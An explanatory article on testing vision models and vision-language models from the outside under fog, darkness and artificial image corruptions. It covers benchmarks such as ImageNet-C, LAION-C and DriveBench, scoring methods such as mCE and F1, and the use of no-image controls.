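# Testing how vision models fail in fog, rain, darkness and other hard conditions

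## What it means to test a vision model from the outside

A vision model is a program that takes in an image and outputs a description of what the image shows. Nearly all current vision models are neural networks, which learn from large collections of labelled photographs. An image taken in fog or darkness can differ a good deal from anything in that collection (researchers then call it out of distribution), and the model's output may be wrong. Testing a model from the outside means changing the conditions in the images, recording the model's output, and mapping where that output stops being good enough. The tester treats the model as a black box, using only its inputs and outputs and not its weights (the numbers set by training) or its internal activity.

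Testers often have to test a vision model from the outside because many companies keep their models' weights closed. A requirement such as "find the cars on this road" is about behaviour, and testing behaviour lets testers compare models with very different designs on one scale. Unlike interpretability, which studies a model's internal computations to explain its outputs, a black-box test doesn't require access to the model's internals.

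### Outputs, failures and scores

A classifier takes a whole image and returns one label from a fixed list and a confidence, usually a number between 0 and 1. It fails on an image when the label is wrong. Its accuracy is the share of images it labels correctly.

A detector has to draw a box around each object in an image, however many there are, and name the object. In *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, Pettersen and Zhu (2026) represent a detection as a class plus an area, given by its upper-left corner, width and height. The detector also gives each box a confidence score, and testers discard boxes that score below a cut-off they choose. A detector can miss an object, draw a box around nothing, name an object wrongly, or put the box in the wrong place.

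A predicted box can be partly in the right place. The usual measure of how well it matches the true box is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes score 1, and boxes that do not overlap score 0. If the predicted box is the right size but sits a third of its width too far to the left, the two boxes share two thirds of a box's area and together cover four thirds, so the IoU is 0.5.

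Testers pick a minimum IoU for a correct detection, very often 0.5. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for validating image analysis, says to choose such a criterion before counting anything. The order matters because a stricter minimum can turn correct detections into errors without any change in the detector.

The tester then matches boxes to objects and counts. A true positive (TP) is a box that matches a real object, a false positive (FP) is a box that matches none, and a false negative (FN) is an object without a box. Detection has no usable count of true negatives, as *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) points out for pedestrians: there is no sensible number of boxes that a detector could have drawn on empty road and did not. Two ratios remain. Precision, TP/(TP + FP), is the share of boxes that are right. Recall, TP/(TP + FN), is the share of real objects that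 the detector found. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, which simplifies to

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Suppose a set of road photographs contains 100 cars. A detector finds 70 of them, misses 30, and draws 10 boxes where there is no car. Its precision is 70/80, or 0.875, its recall is 0.70, and its F1 is 140/180, or 0.78. On a set with 80 cars, a detector that found 70 and drew 30 boxes where there was no car would also have an F1 of 0.78, even though missing a car and detecting one that isn't there have very different consequences on a road.

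For either kind of model, a failure is an output that doesn't meet a stated requirement. The requirement can apply to one object ("detect this car") or a whole set of images ("reach an F1 of 0.65").

### Single errors, failure modes and capability boundaries

*Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) includes a night photograph in which a detector named Faster R-CNN drew a box almost perfectly around a train, with an IoU of 0.917, but labelled it a bus with a confidence of 0.999. The error shows that a detector can be wrong even when its confidence is high. When a detector misses a vehicle entirely, there is no box and therefore no confidence score to check. But one photograph can't show whether darkness caused the mistake or whether this detector also mislabels trains in daylight.

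A failure mode is a describable set of conditions under which a model fails much more often than usual. Finding one takes many images. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors only on clear daytime photographs, then ran them on photographs taken in fog, in rain, in snow and at night. They scored the detectors with mAP50, a common alternative to F1 that does not depend on one confidence cut-off. For each class of object, the tester ranks the boxes by confidence, plots precision against recall as the cut-off moves down the ranking, and takes the area under the curve. mAP50 is the mean of these areas over all classes, counting a box as correct only if its IoU is at least 0.5. *Label-free cell counting and viability prediction with brightfield imaging and deep learning* (2026) averages over images instead of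 classes, because cells are its only class.

One of the five detectors, YOLO11m, scored 0.68 on the clear photographs, 0.69 in fog and 0.32 at night. Compared with clear weather, its score at night fell by 22% for cars, 78% for buses and 91% for trucks. "Buses and trucks at night" is therefore a candidate failure mode, and a much more useful description than "bad weather".

The evidence for it is thin, though. The night photographs contain 2,000 cars but only 57 buses and 22 trucks, and the detector's recall on trucks is based on finding five of those 22. Mahin and colleagues also took their clear photographs from one dataset and the others from another, so different streets and cameras may account for part of the drop. The fog result also suggests this, since fog is unlikely to make detection easier and the foggy scenes were probably easier to begin with.

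A capability boundary separates the conditions in which a model meets its requirement from those in which it does not. Drawing one requires a scale of severity, usually from 0 (the condition is absent) to 1 (the strongest version tested). Li and colleagues made altered images by adding fog, darkness and other conditions to 7,481 real photographs from KITTI, a standard driving dataset, so that the traffic stayed the same while the conditions changed. They required an F1 of at least 0.65 for vehicles. The table gives their results for three detectors on the clear images and on images that combine fog at 0.5 with darkness at 1.

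| Detector | F1, clear | F1, fog and darkness | Meets 0.65 in fog and darkness |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 0.782 | 0.643 | No |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.734 | 0.663 | Yes |
| RT-DETR-L | 0.699 | 0.667 | Yes |

The detector with the best score on clear images is the only one to fail, though by only 0.007. Across all 4,201 weather settings that Li and colleagues measured, it met the requirement more often than either of the others. A good clear-weather score is therefore useful evidence, but the ranking can reverse at a particular setting. The boundary between passing and failing depends on the detector, the scenes and the requirement. At a requirement of 0.70, for example, RT-DETR-L fails even without added fog.

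### Why an average on clear images is not enough

An average score over clear images includes no measurements from fog or darkness, so it cannot show how a model fails in those conditions or where failure begins. Two detectors that both score 0.78 in sunshine may score differently in even a light mist.

Adding difficult images to the test set does not solve this problem if the tester still reports only one number. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (2021) gives the example of a system that is right about everyone in a group that makes up 90% of the data and wrong about everyone else. Its overall accuracy is 90%, but its accuracy for the remaining 10% is zero. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (Reinke, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a less extreme case from practice, in which software outlined instruments in video of operations. Readers could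 not tell from its mean score over all frames that it did much worse in the two most important and complex phases of the procedure.

Sünderhauf, Brock and colleagues (2018), in *The Limits and Potentials of Deep Learning for Robotics*, raised the same concern about robots, which meet conditions that no dataset includes. They wrote that a summary statistic is one data point "over a mixture of scene conditions". They still wanted datasets for training and for a first screening of models, but they recommended a much older discipline for finding out where a model begins to fail.

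### Psychophysics and PsyPhy

Psychophysics is the quantitative study of how an observer's responses depend on controlled stimuli. Gustav Fechner, a German physicist and philosopher, set out many of its methods in 1860. The experimenter varies one physical property of a stimulus, such as the brightness of a flash, and records whether the observer detects it at each level. Near the limit of detection, the same person can detect a flash on one trial and miss an identical one on the next. The threshold is therefore defined by convention as the level that the observer detects on a set share of trials, commonly half. *Psychophysical Evaluation of Deep Re-Identification Models* (2020) stresses that the method requires no theory of the eye or the brain. This makes psychophysics suitable for testing black boxes.

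RichardWebster, Anthony and Scheirer (2016), in *PsyPhy*, applied the procedure to image classifiers. They tested five well-known networks of the time (AlexNet, CaffeNet, GoogleNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19), all trained on the same 1,000 classes of photographs. For each network and class, they first found the "preferred view", the image with the highest score for the correct class, so any change could only lower the score or leave it the same. They then altered this image with blur, noise, occlusion and changes in brightness, contrast and sharpness, in 200 steps of increasing strength that were finer near the start. At each step they computed the share of classes that the network still got right.

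Plotting that share against the strength of the change gives an item-response curve, which shows where the decline begins. The study used about nine million altered photographs, plus computer-rendered images of 40 objects that the researchers could rotate and resize.

The networks classified images among 1,000 labels and, in a second task, matched a sample image to one of two candidates. For the matching task, RichardWebster and colleagues compared the activity of the network's last feature layer across the images. The matching task in PsyPhy is therefore not strictly a black-box test, although it yields the same kind of curve.

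It also produced the clearest example of a failure that a summary score would have hidden. When the researchers shrank an object to 20% of its original size, a person could still see its structure clearly, but all five networks' accuracy on the matching task fell to about 60% or lower, compared with 50% for guessing.

In the classification task, accuracy dropped quickly as the researchers raised the contrast, but held up well as they lowered it until very little contrast was left. From this they predicted that driving systems built on such networks would work better in the dark. In Mahin and colleagues' tests on night photographs, however, all five detectors lost more than half of their clear-weather score. The two experiments used different models and tasks, but a simpler reason to distrust the prediction is that lowering the contrast of a daylight photograph leaves out headlight glare,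 sensor noise and much else that happens at night.

RichardWebster and colleagues also ran 24 people through shortened versions of the tests. People and networks behaved at all alike in only two of eleven experiments. People usually did better than the networks, but they did worse than the networks when contrast fell or brightness rose. The comparison is rough because each person had only five trials per condition, at a single strength, and chose among three labels while the networks chose among 1,000.

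The networks in PsyPhy are now museum pieces, but the method has carried over to models that handle both text and images. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which the researchers showed such models patterns of varying contrast, ten times per condition, and asked whether a pattern was there. To the answers they fitted a curve that is standard in work on human vision,

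P(c) = 1 − exp(−(c/α)^β)

where P is the probability of detection at contrast c, α shifts the curve along the contrast axis and β sets its steepness. The threshold is the contrast at which P reaches one half, so c = α(ln 2)^(1/β). *A Stevens's Power Law Check-up of GPT-5.5's Implicit Reading of Visual Encoding* (2026) borrows a different classical procedure, in which the observer assigns numbers to stimuli of different intensity. The result is an exponent for how GPT-5.5's answers grow with the true quantity. It measures distortion over the whole range and gives no point of failure.

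### Vision Checklist

Software engineers have long tested programs from the outside, checking their behaviour case by case without reading the code. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) adapted this approach to language models and called it CheckList. Their tool arranges general capabilities and types of test in a grid, and helps users generate cases for each combination. In a user study, people with CheckList wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as people without it.

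*Vision Checklist* (Du, Legastelois and colleagues, 2022) proposed a counterpart for image classifiers. It divides an image into patches and applies one of four basic operations: rotating, covering, blurring or shuffling them. The user chooses whether to alter patches at random, only in the centre or only at the edge. Each test states a hypothesis, for instance that a given percentage of images will keep their label after a given percentage of patches are rotated. The report lists pass rates. Du and colleagues meant it to go into a model card, a document describing a model's intended use and measured performance, where a regulator or buyer could read it.

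The checklist was tried on two classifiers, a vision transformer (ViT) and the older ResNet-50. Covering patches of an image hurt performance more than rotating or blurring them, and changes at the centre hurt more than changes at the edge. ViT withstood the patch changes better than ResNet-50. A further test used photographs of birds on swapped backgrounds. Average performance was again high, but performance on the worst combination of bird and background was relatively poor.

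Some of the tests in the checklist are not black-box tests. Its search for adversarial examples, tiny changes computed to make a model err, uses the model's gradients and so needs access to its weights. The hypotheses can also be unreliable. Shuffling the patches of a photograph may destroy the object, so a changed label doesn't clearly show that the model failed. None of the four basic operators imitates fog, rain or darkness, though Du and colleagues left the list open for others to add operators that suit their own field.

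## Benchmarks that worsen images in fixed steps

RichardWebster and colleagues altered their images in 200 steps of increasing strength. Most later benchmarks use five or fewer. These benchmarks give less detail, but because everyone tests on the same kinds of altered image, researchers can compare scores from different laboratories.

### ImageNet-C and mean corruption error

Most of these benchmarks follow the pattern of ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 corruptions to the validation photographs of ImageNet, a dataset of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes.

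| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each of the 15 corruptions comes in five severities, so every photograph has 75 altered versions. Hendrycks and Dietterich varied the corruptions at random where they could, so no two images have the same fog. The fog is a random cloud pattern laid over the whole picture, so it does not thicken with distance as real fog does.

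The benchmark is meant to test networks on corruptions that were not in their training data. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore asked researchers not to train on any of its 15 corruptions, and supplied four others for tuning.

Some corruptions are much harder than others, and a plain average of error rates would be dominated by the hard ones. To adjust for this, they divided each network's errors by those of a fixed baseline, AlexNet, a network from 2012. The corruption error (CE) of a classifier on one corruption is

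CE = (E1 + E2 + E3 + E4 + E5) / (A1 + A2 + A3 + A4 + A5)

where E1 to E5 are the classifier's error rates at the five severities and A1 to A5 are AlexNet's. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 CE values, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

Suppose a newer network gets 35%, 45%, 60%, 75% and 85% of images wrong as the fog thickens, while AlexNet gets 55%, 67%, 78%, 87% and 93% wrong. The sums are 300 and 380, so the newer network's CE for fog is 300/380, or 79%. Repeating this calculation for the other 14 corruptions and averaging all 15 values would give its mCE. In the published results for ResNet-50, the 15 values range from 57% for brightness to 89% for frosted glass, and the mCE is 76.7%.

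The newer network in this example makes fewer errors than AlexNet at every severity, but it also makes fewer errors on clean images. If its clean error is 24% and AlexNet's is 44%, which is close to the true figures for ResNet-50 and AlexNet, subtracting the clean error at each of the five severities leaves 300 − 120 = 180 for the newer network and 380 − 220 = 160 for AlexNet. The ratio of the two, the relative corruption error, is 112.5%, which means that fog raises the newer network's error more than it raises AlexNet's.

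Hendrycks and Dietterich found this pattern in real networks. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, error on clean images fell from 43.5% to 23.9% and the mCE fell from 100 to 76.7, but the average relative corruption error rose slightly, to 105. They concluded that robustness itself had barely changed.

The relative measure is somewhat unfair to accurate networks, though. AlexNet can lose at most 56.5 percentage points of accuracy to corruption, while ResNet-50 can lose 76.1. A corruption that wiped out the image would therefore give ResNet-50 a relative error of about 135%, which would not measure its robustness. Some networks also did better on both measures. The much larger ResNeXt-101 had an mCE of 62.2 and a relative error of 80.1. DenseNet-121 made more errors than ResNet-50 on clean images and fewer on corrupted ones.

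A companion dataset, ImageNet-P, contains sequences in which the picture changes very slightly from frame to frame. In sequences that gradually rescale the picture, ResNet-18's predicted label changed between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time.

ImageNet-C is still in use. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) reports mCE on it and on newer variants, including ImageNet-3DCC, whose 12 corruptions take account of the scene's three-dimensional layout. *SwordBench* (2026) applies the original corruptions to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Gaussian noise visibly lowered CLIP's accuracy from severity 3, and shot noise from severity 4. The main tests leave out severity 5 because the corruption is often strong enough to hide the object, in which case a wrong label is hardly a failure of the model.

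### The same corruptions for object detectors

*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) applied the 15 corruptions at five severities to three detection datasets: PASCAL VOC and COCO, which contain general photographs, and Cityscapes, which contains street scenes. The corrupted versions are called Pascal-C, COCO-C and Cityscapes-C.

They compared each detector with its own performance on clean images instead of with a baseline network. Mean performance under corruption (mPC) is the detector's average precision, averaged over all 75 combinations of corruption and severity. Relative performance under corruption (rPC) is mPC divided by the score on clean images, which gives the share of performance the detector keeps. The results for Faster R-CNN were as follows.

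| Dataset | Clean score | mPC | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | 80.5 | 48.6 | 60% |
| COCO | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50% |
| Cityscapes | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33% |

Cityscapes may have come out worst because it contains many small objects. PASCAL's better result may partly reflect the scoring. On PASCAL, a box counts as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5, while on the other two datasets the score is an average over minimum IoUs from 0.5 to 0.95. A corruption that makes the detector place its boxes slightly off would therefore lower the PASCAL score only a little, but the other two scores considerably.

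The experiments also suggest where in a detector the damage happens. A detector has a backbone, which turns the image into features, and a head, which turns the features into boxes. Giving Faster R-CNN the largest backbone in the study raised its COCO score by 5.0 points on clean images and 5.2 on corrupted ones. Cascade R-CNN, which has a more elaborate head, gained 4.1 points on clean images but only 1.9 on corrupted ones, apparently because a better head can't do much with features that the corruption has already spoiled.

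When Michaelis and colleagues added copies of the training photographs, rendered in the styles of various artworks, to the training set, Faster R-CNN's score on corrupted Cityscapes images rose from 12.2 to 17.2, while its score on clean images barely changed.

They also found no simple relationship between how much a corruption changes the pixels and how much harm it does. Impulse noise had a drastic effect even though it changes only a few pixels. Fog changes nearly every pixel but leaves edges and other local structure in place. Testing whether any of these scores predict performance in real weather requires real photographs.

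### Networks that differ only in their random seed

A benchmark score measures one trained network, though researchers often treat it as a measure of the network's design. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption by training 50 copies of ResNet-50 on the same photographs with the same procedure. They changed only the random seed, which controls the chance elements of training, such as the starting weights. They then tested all 50 on clean photographs and on ImageNet-C at severity 5.

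| Images | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The copies had nearly the same accuracy on clean images. On pixelated images their accuracy averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 percentage points, more than 20 times the spread on clean images. A copy's accuracy on one type of corruption was hard to predict from its accuracy on clean images or on other corruptions.

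D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on data like the training data. Those models may behave very differently on other data. Training on ordinary photographs does little to determine how a network handles pixelation, so the result depends heavily on chance.

Much more training data did not eliminate this variation. The researchers took BiT, a larger network already trained on a far bigger collection of images, and repeated only its final stage of training 30 times. The copies averaged 86.2% accuracy on clean images, again with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, but the standard deviation was 1.9 points on the contrast corruption. Ten classifiers of retinal photographs also varied in performance on images from a type of camera absent from their training data.

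A gap of two or three points between two designs on a single corruption may therefore be due to chance, unless the researchers trained each design several times. The mCE is probably steadier, since chance differences on 15 weakly related corruptions should partly cancel out.

An average can also hide changes within a single network. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, recommend keeping the clean and corrupted results for each image together. If a corruption turns 12% of a network's answers from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right, accuracy falls by only 8 percentage points, although 16% of the answers switched between right and wrong. These paired results also help in choosing which images to re-test with a physical camera.

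### LAION-C and the comparison with people

ImageNet-C tests how a network handles unfamiliar images only if noise, blur and fog are unfamiliar to that network. This was a fair assumption for networks trained only on ImageNet's photographs. But many newer models learn from hundreds of millions or billions of pictures gathered from the web, where blurred, noisy and heavily compressed images are common. A high score from such a model may mean that it can handle unfamiliar images, or only that it saw similar ones in training.

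Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) give three kinds of evidence for the second explanation in *LAION-C*. They searched LAION-400M, a large public collection of web images, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found pictures that looked like the benchmark's. They also found that current models' scores on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C had levelled off. Finally, they used CLIP features to compute the FID, a standard measure of distance between sets of images. The distance from the LAION images was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for their own new test images.

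Those new images make up LAION-C. It has six distortions, chosen to be rare even on the web.

| Distortion | Effect on the photograph |
|---|---|
| Mosaic | Small pictures of similar colour replace its tiles |
| Glitched | Horizontal lines cover it, and segments and colour channels shift |
| Vertical lines | Bent vertical strokes replace it, keeping its colours |
| Geometric shapes | Overlapping squares, circles and stars cover it |
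| Stickers | Patches of other images cover parts of it |
| Luminance checkerboard | The cells of a grid become alternately lighter and darker |

Each distortion has five intensities. The task is almost perfectly solvable at the weakest, but at the strongest either people or a standard vision transformer can only guess. The benchmark has 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, with 273 photographs in each, and 131,040 distorted images in total.

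Li, Klein and colleagues trained a large vision transformer directly on the six distortions to check whether such an unusual benchmark could be solved. Its accuracy rose from 24.6% to 67.4% on Stickers and from 51.2% to 93.6% on Vertical lines. The distorted images therefore keep plenty of information about the object, even where models not trained on the distortions fail to use it.

The study tested 58 vision models, as well as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a subset. For comparison, 19 students with normal or corrected vision each did 600 trials in a dark room, for a total of 11,400. In each trial, a student saw a distorted picture for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Students who performed well earned a bonus.

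The best models matched or beat the best people. They were about level on Mosaic, Glitched and Vertical lines, although people were still ahead at the strongest setting of Vertical lines. The best model was far ahead on Stickers, Geometric shapes and Luminance checkerboard. In the PsyPhy experiments of 2016, by contrast, people usually did better than the networks.

The comparison slightly favours the models because it sets the best of 58 models against the best of 19 people. Most of the models also did worse than people on Mosaic and Glitched. Even so, the large leads on the other three distortions are strong evidence that some vision models can recognise objects under distortions they have probably never seen. They are much weaker evidence about how models perform in bad weather, because Li, Klein and colleagues made the distortions unfamiliar by making them unrealistic, for example by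 turning an image into a mosaic of other photographs.

### Error consistency

Two observers with the same accuracy can fail on entirely different images. Error consistency, a measure that Geirhos and colleagues proposed in 2020, compares how often two observers are both right or both wrong with how often that would happen by chance. If the observers' accuracies are p and q, the expected agreement is

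e = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

and, with o as the observed agreement, error consistency is

κ = (o − e) / (1 − e)

If a person and a model each label 80% of images correctly, they would both be right or both be wrong on 68% of images by chance (0.64 + 0.04). If they actually agree in this way on 84%, κ is 0.16/0.32, or 0.5. A κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same images, and a κ of 0 means their failures overlap no more than they would by chance.

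In *LAION-C*, κ between people and models ranged from 0 to 0.4, about the same range that studies of older, weaker models had found. So models have become much more accurate, but the images they fail on are no closer to the ones people find hard. They probably use different cues from people, including the background around the object. A tester's sense of which images look hard is therefore a poor guide to where a model will fail.

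### Vision-language models under visual stress

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text, usually a question, and answers in text. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 VLMs on images altered in 49 ways, most at three severities. The questions came from MMBench, which is mostly about what is visible in the picture, and MMMU-Pro, which has professional-level questions with ten answer options each.

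The severity levels were a poor guide to how much accuracy fell. Averaged over nine of the models, MMBench accuracy fell by 1.6 points under the strongest darkening and by 8.1 points under the mildest frosted-glass blur. "Low" and "high" rank only the settings of a single corruption, so they can't be used to compare different corruptions.

Turning the image upside down hurt the models' performance more than 39 of the 42 graded corruptions did at full strength. Some of that drop may not reflect a weakness in the models, because flipping an image changes the correct answer to questions about which object is above another.

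*RoboStressBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead sorts difficulties by physical cause. It contains about 7,200 examples of scenes a robot might face. It describes an image as the product of material, viewpoint, lighting and geometry, and divides these into 16 kinds of stress, such as transparent objects, odd camera angles, underexposure and clutter. Some images come from existing datasets and already had the difficulty, some are edited versions of ordinary images, and some are new photographs. The models answer multiple-choice questions or point to a place in the picture.

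The most harmful stress depended on the task. Geometry, which includes occlusion and clutter, generally hurt performance most when the model had to locate an object, find a place to put one, or judge spatial relations. When the task was to choose a plan of action, several models held up fairly well under difficult geometry, but material or viewpoint hurt them more. Poor lighting noticeably hurt some models on questions about the state of an object.

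The best of the 16 models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, reached 58.1% overall, against 46.2% for GPT-5.5 and 44.8% for Gemini 3.1. The ranking may be unreliable because the researchers limited answers to 64 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), which can cut off a model that reasons before it answers. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), which set a limit of 128 tokens, GPT-5.5 returned an empty answer to 38% of questions even with the image attached.

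*RoboStressBench* also mostly uses different pictures and questions for each kind of stress, so a low score under geometric stress does not by itself show that geometry caused it. The edited images allow a cleaner comparison because the question stays the same before and after editing. On these pairs, the Qwen3.6 models' accuracy fell from 64.3% to 40.1%, while the InternVL3.5 models' accuracy went from 10.0% to 9.9%. The InternVL3.5 models had so little accuracy to lose that their small drop does not show they are robust.

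### DriveBench, and why the tests need a control with no image

A model can also look robust because it was not using the image. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) found this in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* using DriveBench, a set of 20,498 questions about road scenes. They tested 12 VLMs on the original images, images with 15 kinds of corruption (including fog, rain, darkness and a failed camera), and completely black images.

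Most models' scores changed little under corruption. On questions about what the car itself would do next, people's score fell from 69.5 to 54.1, while GPT-4o's fell only from 45.4 to 44.3. GPT-4o scored 50.0 on the same questions with a black image. On multiple-choice questions about the movement of nearby objects, where guessing would give about 33%, GPT-4o was right 59.0% of the time with the image and 59.5% without it.

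The questions often named the camera and gave the object's coordinates in the picture, and these clues let a model make a decent guess about how the object was moving. In DriveBench's source dataset, "going straight" was also the right answer to 78.6% of questions about the car's own movement. Xie and colleagues rebalanced the answers, but one model, LLaVA-1.5, still answered "going ahead" under every corruption.

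Qwen2-VL-72B relied more on the image. Its score on questions about nearby objects fell from 60.0% to 23.5% when the picture was black. The black images were needed to distinguish a model that sees well through fog from one that ignores the picture, since both would score about the same as the fog thickens.

The models also seldom mentioned that anything was wrong with the image unless the question did. When the question named the corruption, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 13 points for darkness and 9 for fog, and some models replied that they could not tell from such an image. That is arguably the better answer for a driving system, but an accuracy score counts it as an error.

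A control with no image fixes the lowest point of the scale. An ordinary classifier or detector hardly needs one: it has no question to take clues from, so with a black image the classifier can only guess and the detector has nothing to find. For a VLM the floor can be far above guessing, and testers have to measure it. Saxena and colleagues build it into their score. They call the difference between accuracy with the clean image and accuracy with no image the visual gain, and divide the loss from a corruption by it:

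relative corruption error = (clean accuracy − corrupted accuracy) / visual gain

(The name is the same as Hendrycks and Dietterich's, but the formula is different.) At 100%, the corruption has removed everything the image contributed.

The adjustment can reverse which benchmark shows the more serious loss. Qwen3-VL-8B lost 30.2 points to the worst alteration on MMBench and 9.0 on MMMU-Pro. Its visual gain, the points the image had contributed, was 48.2 on MMBench and 11.4 on MMMU-Pro, so it lost 63% of that gain on MMBench and 79% on MMMU-Pro. The MMMU-Pro figures are less certain because they rest on only 532 questions.

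*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) found that four leading models of the time kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy across six well-known benchmarks when the researchers removed the images. The models often described the missing images in detail. A small text-only model, trained on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, beat radiologists on held-out questions by more than 10% on average.

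The wording of the no-image control also affects the score. GPT-5.1 did worse when told that there was no image and that it should guess than when given the usual question without the image or any mention that it was missing. A test that announces the missing image can therefore underestimate how much of the ordinary score does not depend on seeing the image.

The control is still needed with newer models, but some newer question sets are much harder to answer without the image. In *HumanVQA* (2026), models still answered 49–60% of questions correctly without it. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models fell from 40–69% on the basic questions to 5–9% when the image was removed. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) reports a similar drop for GPT-6 Astra, which passed only four of 522 tasks on all three attempts without images.

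| Questions | Model | With image | Without image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveBench, nearby objects (Xie and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| MMBench (Saxena and colleagues) | Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.2% | 42.0% |
| *HumanVQA* | GPT-6-Luna | 88.4% | 54.3% |
| *Humanity's Sixth Sense* | GPT-6 Astra | 53.6% | 6.6% |

A model that answers a question correctly without the image may have guessed. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, at least one of five models answered correctly without the image on 46% of 4,751 questions. Five models guessing independently among four options would produce at least one right answer 76% of the time, so the 46% figure does not mean that the text revealed the answers to that share of the questions.

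An answer that stays the same as the image gets worse does not prove that the model ignored the image. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a test that covered 25%, 50% and then 75% of each picture with grey squares. Between 48% and 65% of the answers, depending on the model, never changed. Some of those models may have ignored the picture, but in other cases the uncovered part may have been enough to answer from.

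### The point of failure, and conditions that occur together

Testing at five severities can at best show that a model starts to fail somewhere between two of them. The usual scores lose even that information. A classifier whose error rate jumps from 10% at the first three severities to 90% at the last two has the same corruption error as one that gets 42% wrong at every severity, because both sets of error rates add up to 210%.

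The steps often have no physical unit, so "fog, severity 3" does not correspond to any visibility in metres. Michaelis and colleagues also used Foggy Cityscapes, a dataset whose artificial fog is defined by visibility in metres. Faster R-CNN kept 83% of its clean score at a visibility of roughly 600 metres, 69% at 300 metres and 51% at 150 metres. Results in metres are more useful to an engineer, but finding where a detector first fails to meet its requirement takes a finer search than these three widely spaced points.

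ImageNet-C and its detection version also apply each corruption separately, apart from light JPEG compression when the images are saved. Real conditions occur together, such as rain at night, or fog and motion blur in images taken from a moving car. Wu and colleagues allow an image to carry several stress labels, but they analyse it under the dominant one.

Testing every combination of corruptions in fixed steps quickly becomes impractical. Testing each pair of ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions at every severity would require 2,625 versions of each photograph. Testing every mixture, with each corruption either absent or at one of five severities, would require about 470 billion. Yet combining corruptions can change the result, as it did on the KITTI photographs, where fog and darkness together reversed the ranking of the three detectors.

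## Experiments that find the conditions in which a detector starts to fail

The five severity levels of a standard benchmark can be far too mild to make a model fail. Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, matched ImageNet-C's artificial fog to fog of known visibility and found that severities 1 to 5 correspond to visibilities of roughly 110 down to 55 metres. Across this range, five small vision-language models identified objects about as accurately as they did in clean images. Their accuracy fell halfway from its clean-image level to chance only when visibility dropped to 12 to 16 metres. To find where a model starts to fail, a tester has to keep worsening the image in small steps until the output goes wrong.

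### The first failure coefficient

Pettersen and Zhu do this with one photograph and one condition at a time. They add fog, say, to a clear photograph, raise its strength from 0 towards 1, and note the strength at which the detector's output first changes. They call this number the first failure coefficient (FFC):

FFC(x) = the smallest i at which M(φ(x, i)) differs from M(x)

Here x is the clear photograph, M is the detector, and φ(x, i) is the photograph with the condition added at strength i. Two outputs count as the same if they have the same class and their boxes overlap by more than a chosen amount. The mean over all the photographs is the average first failure coefficient (AFFC). A detector with a higher AFFC tolerates more of the condition before its output changes.

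The search goes up from 0 in steps of 2.5% and stops at the first change, so it needs at most 40 altered versions of a photograph for each condition. Pettersen and Zhu used 100 photographs, 60 from dashboard cameras and 40 from COCO. They produced seven conditions with Automold, a software library of road-image effects, and tested four detectors.

| Condition | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv11s | YOLOv5s | Detectron2 |
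|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Rain | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Snow | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Shadow | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Sun flare | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Brightening | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Darkening | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Mean of the seven | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.40 |

Faster R-CNN scored highest in every condition and averaged 71.9%. The two YOLO models averaged about 43%, and Detectron2 averaged 39.6%. Detectron2 is a software library that contains several detectors, including Faster R-CNN, so the gap between Faster R-CNN and Detectron2 may be due as much to settings as to design.

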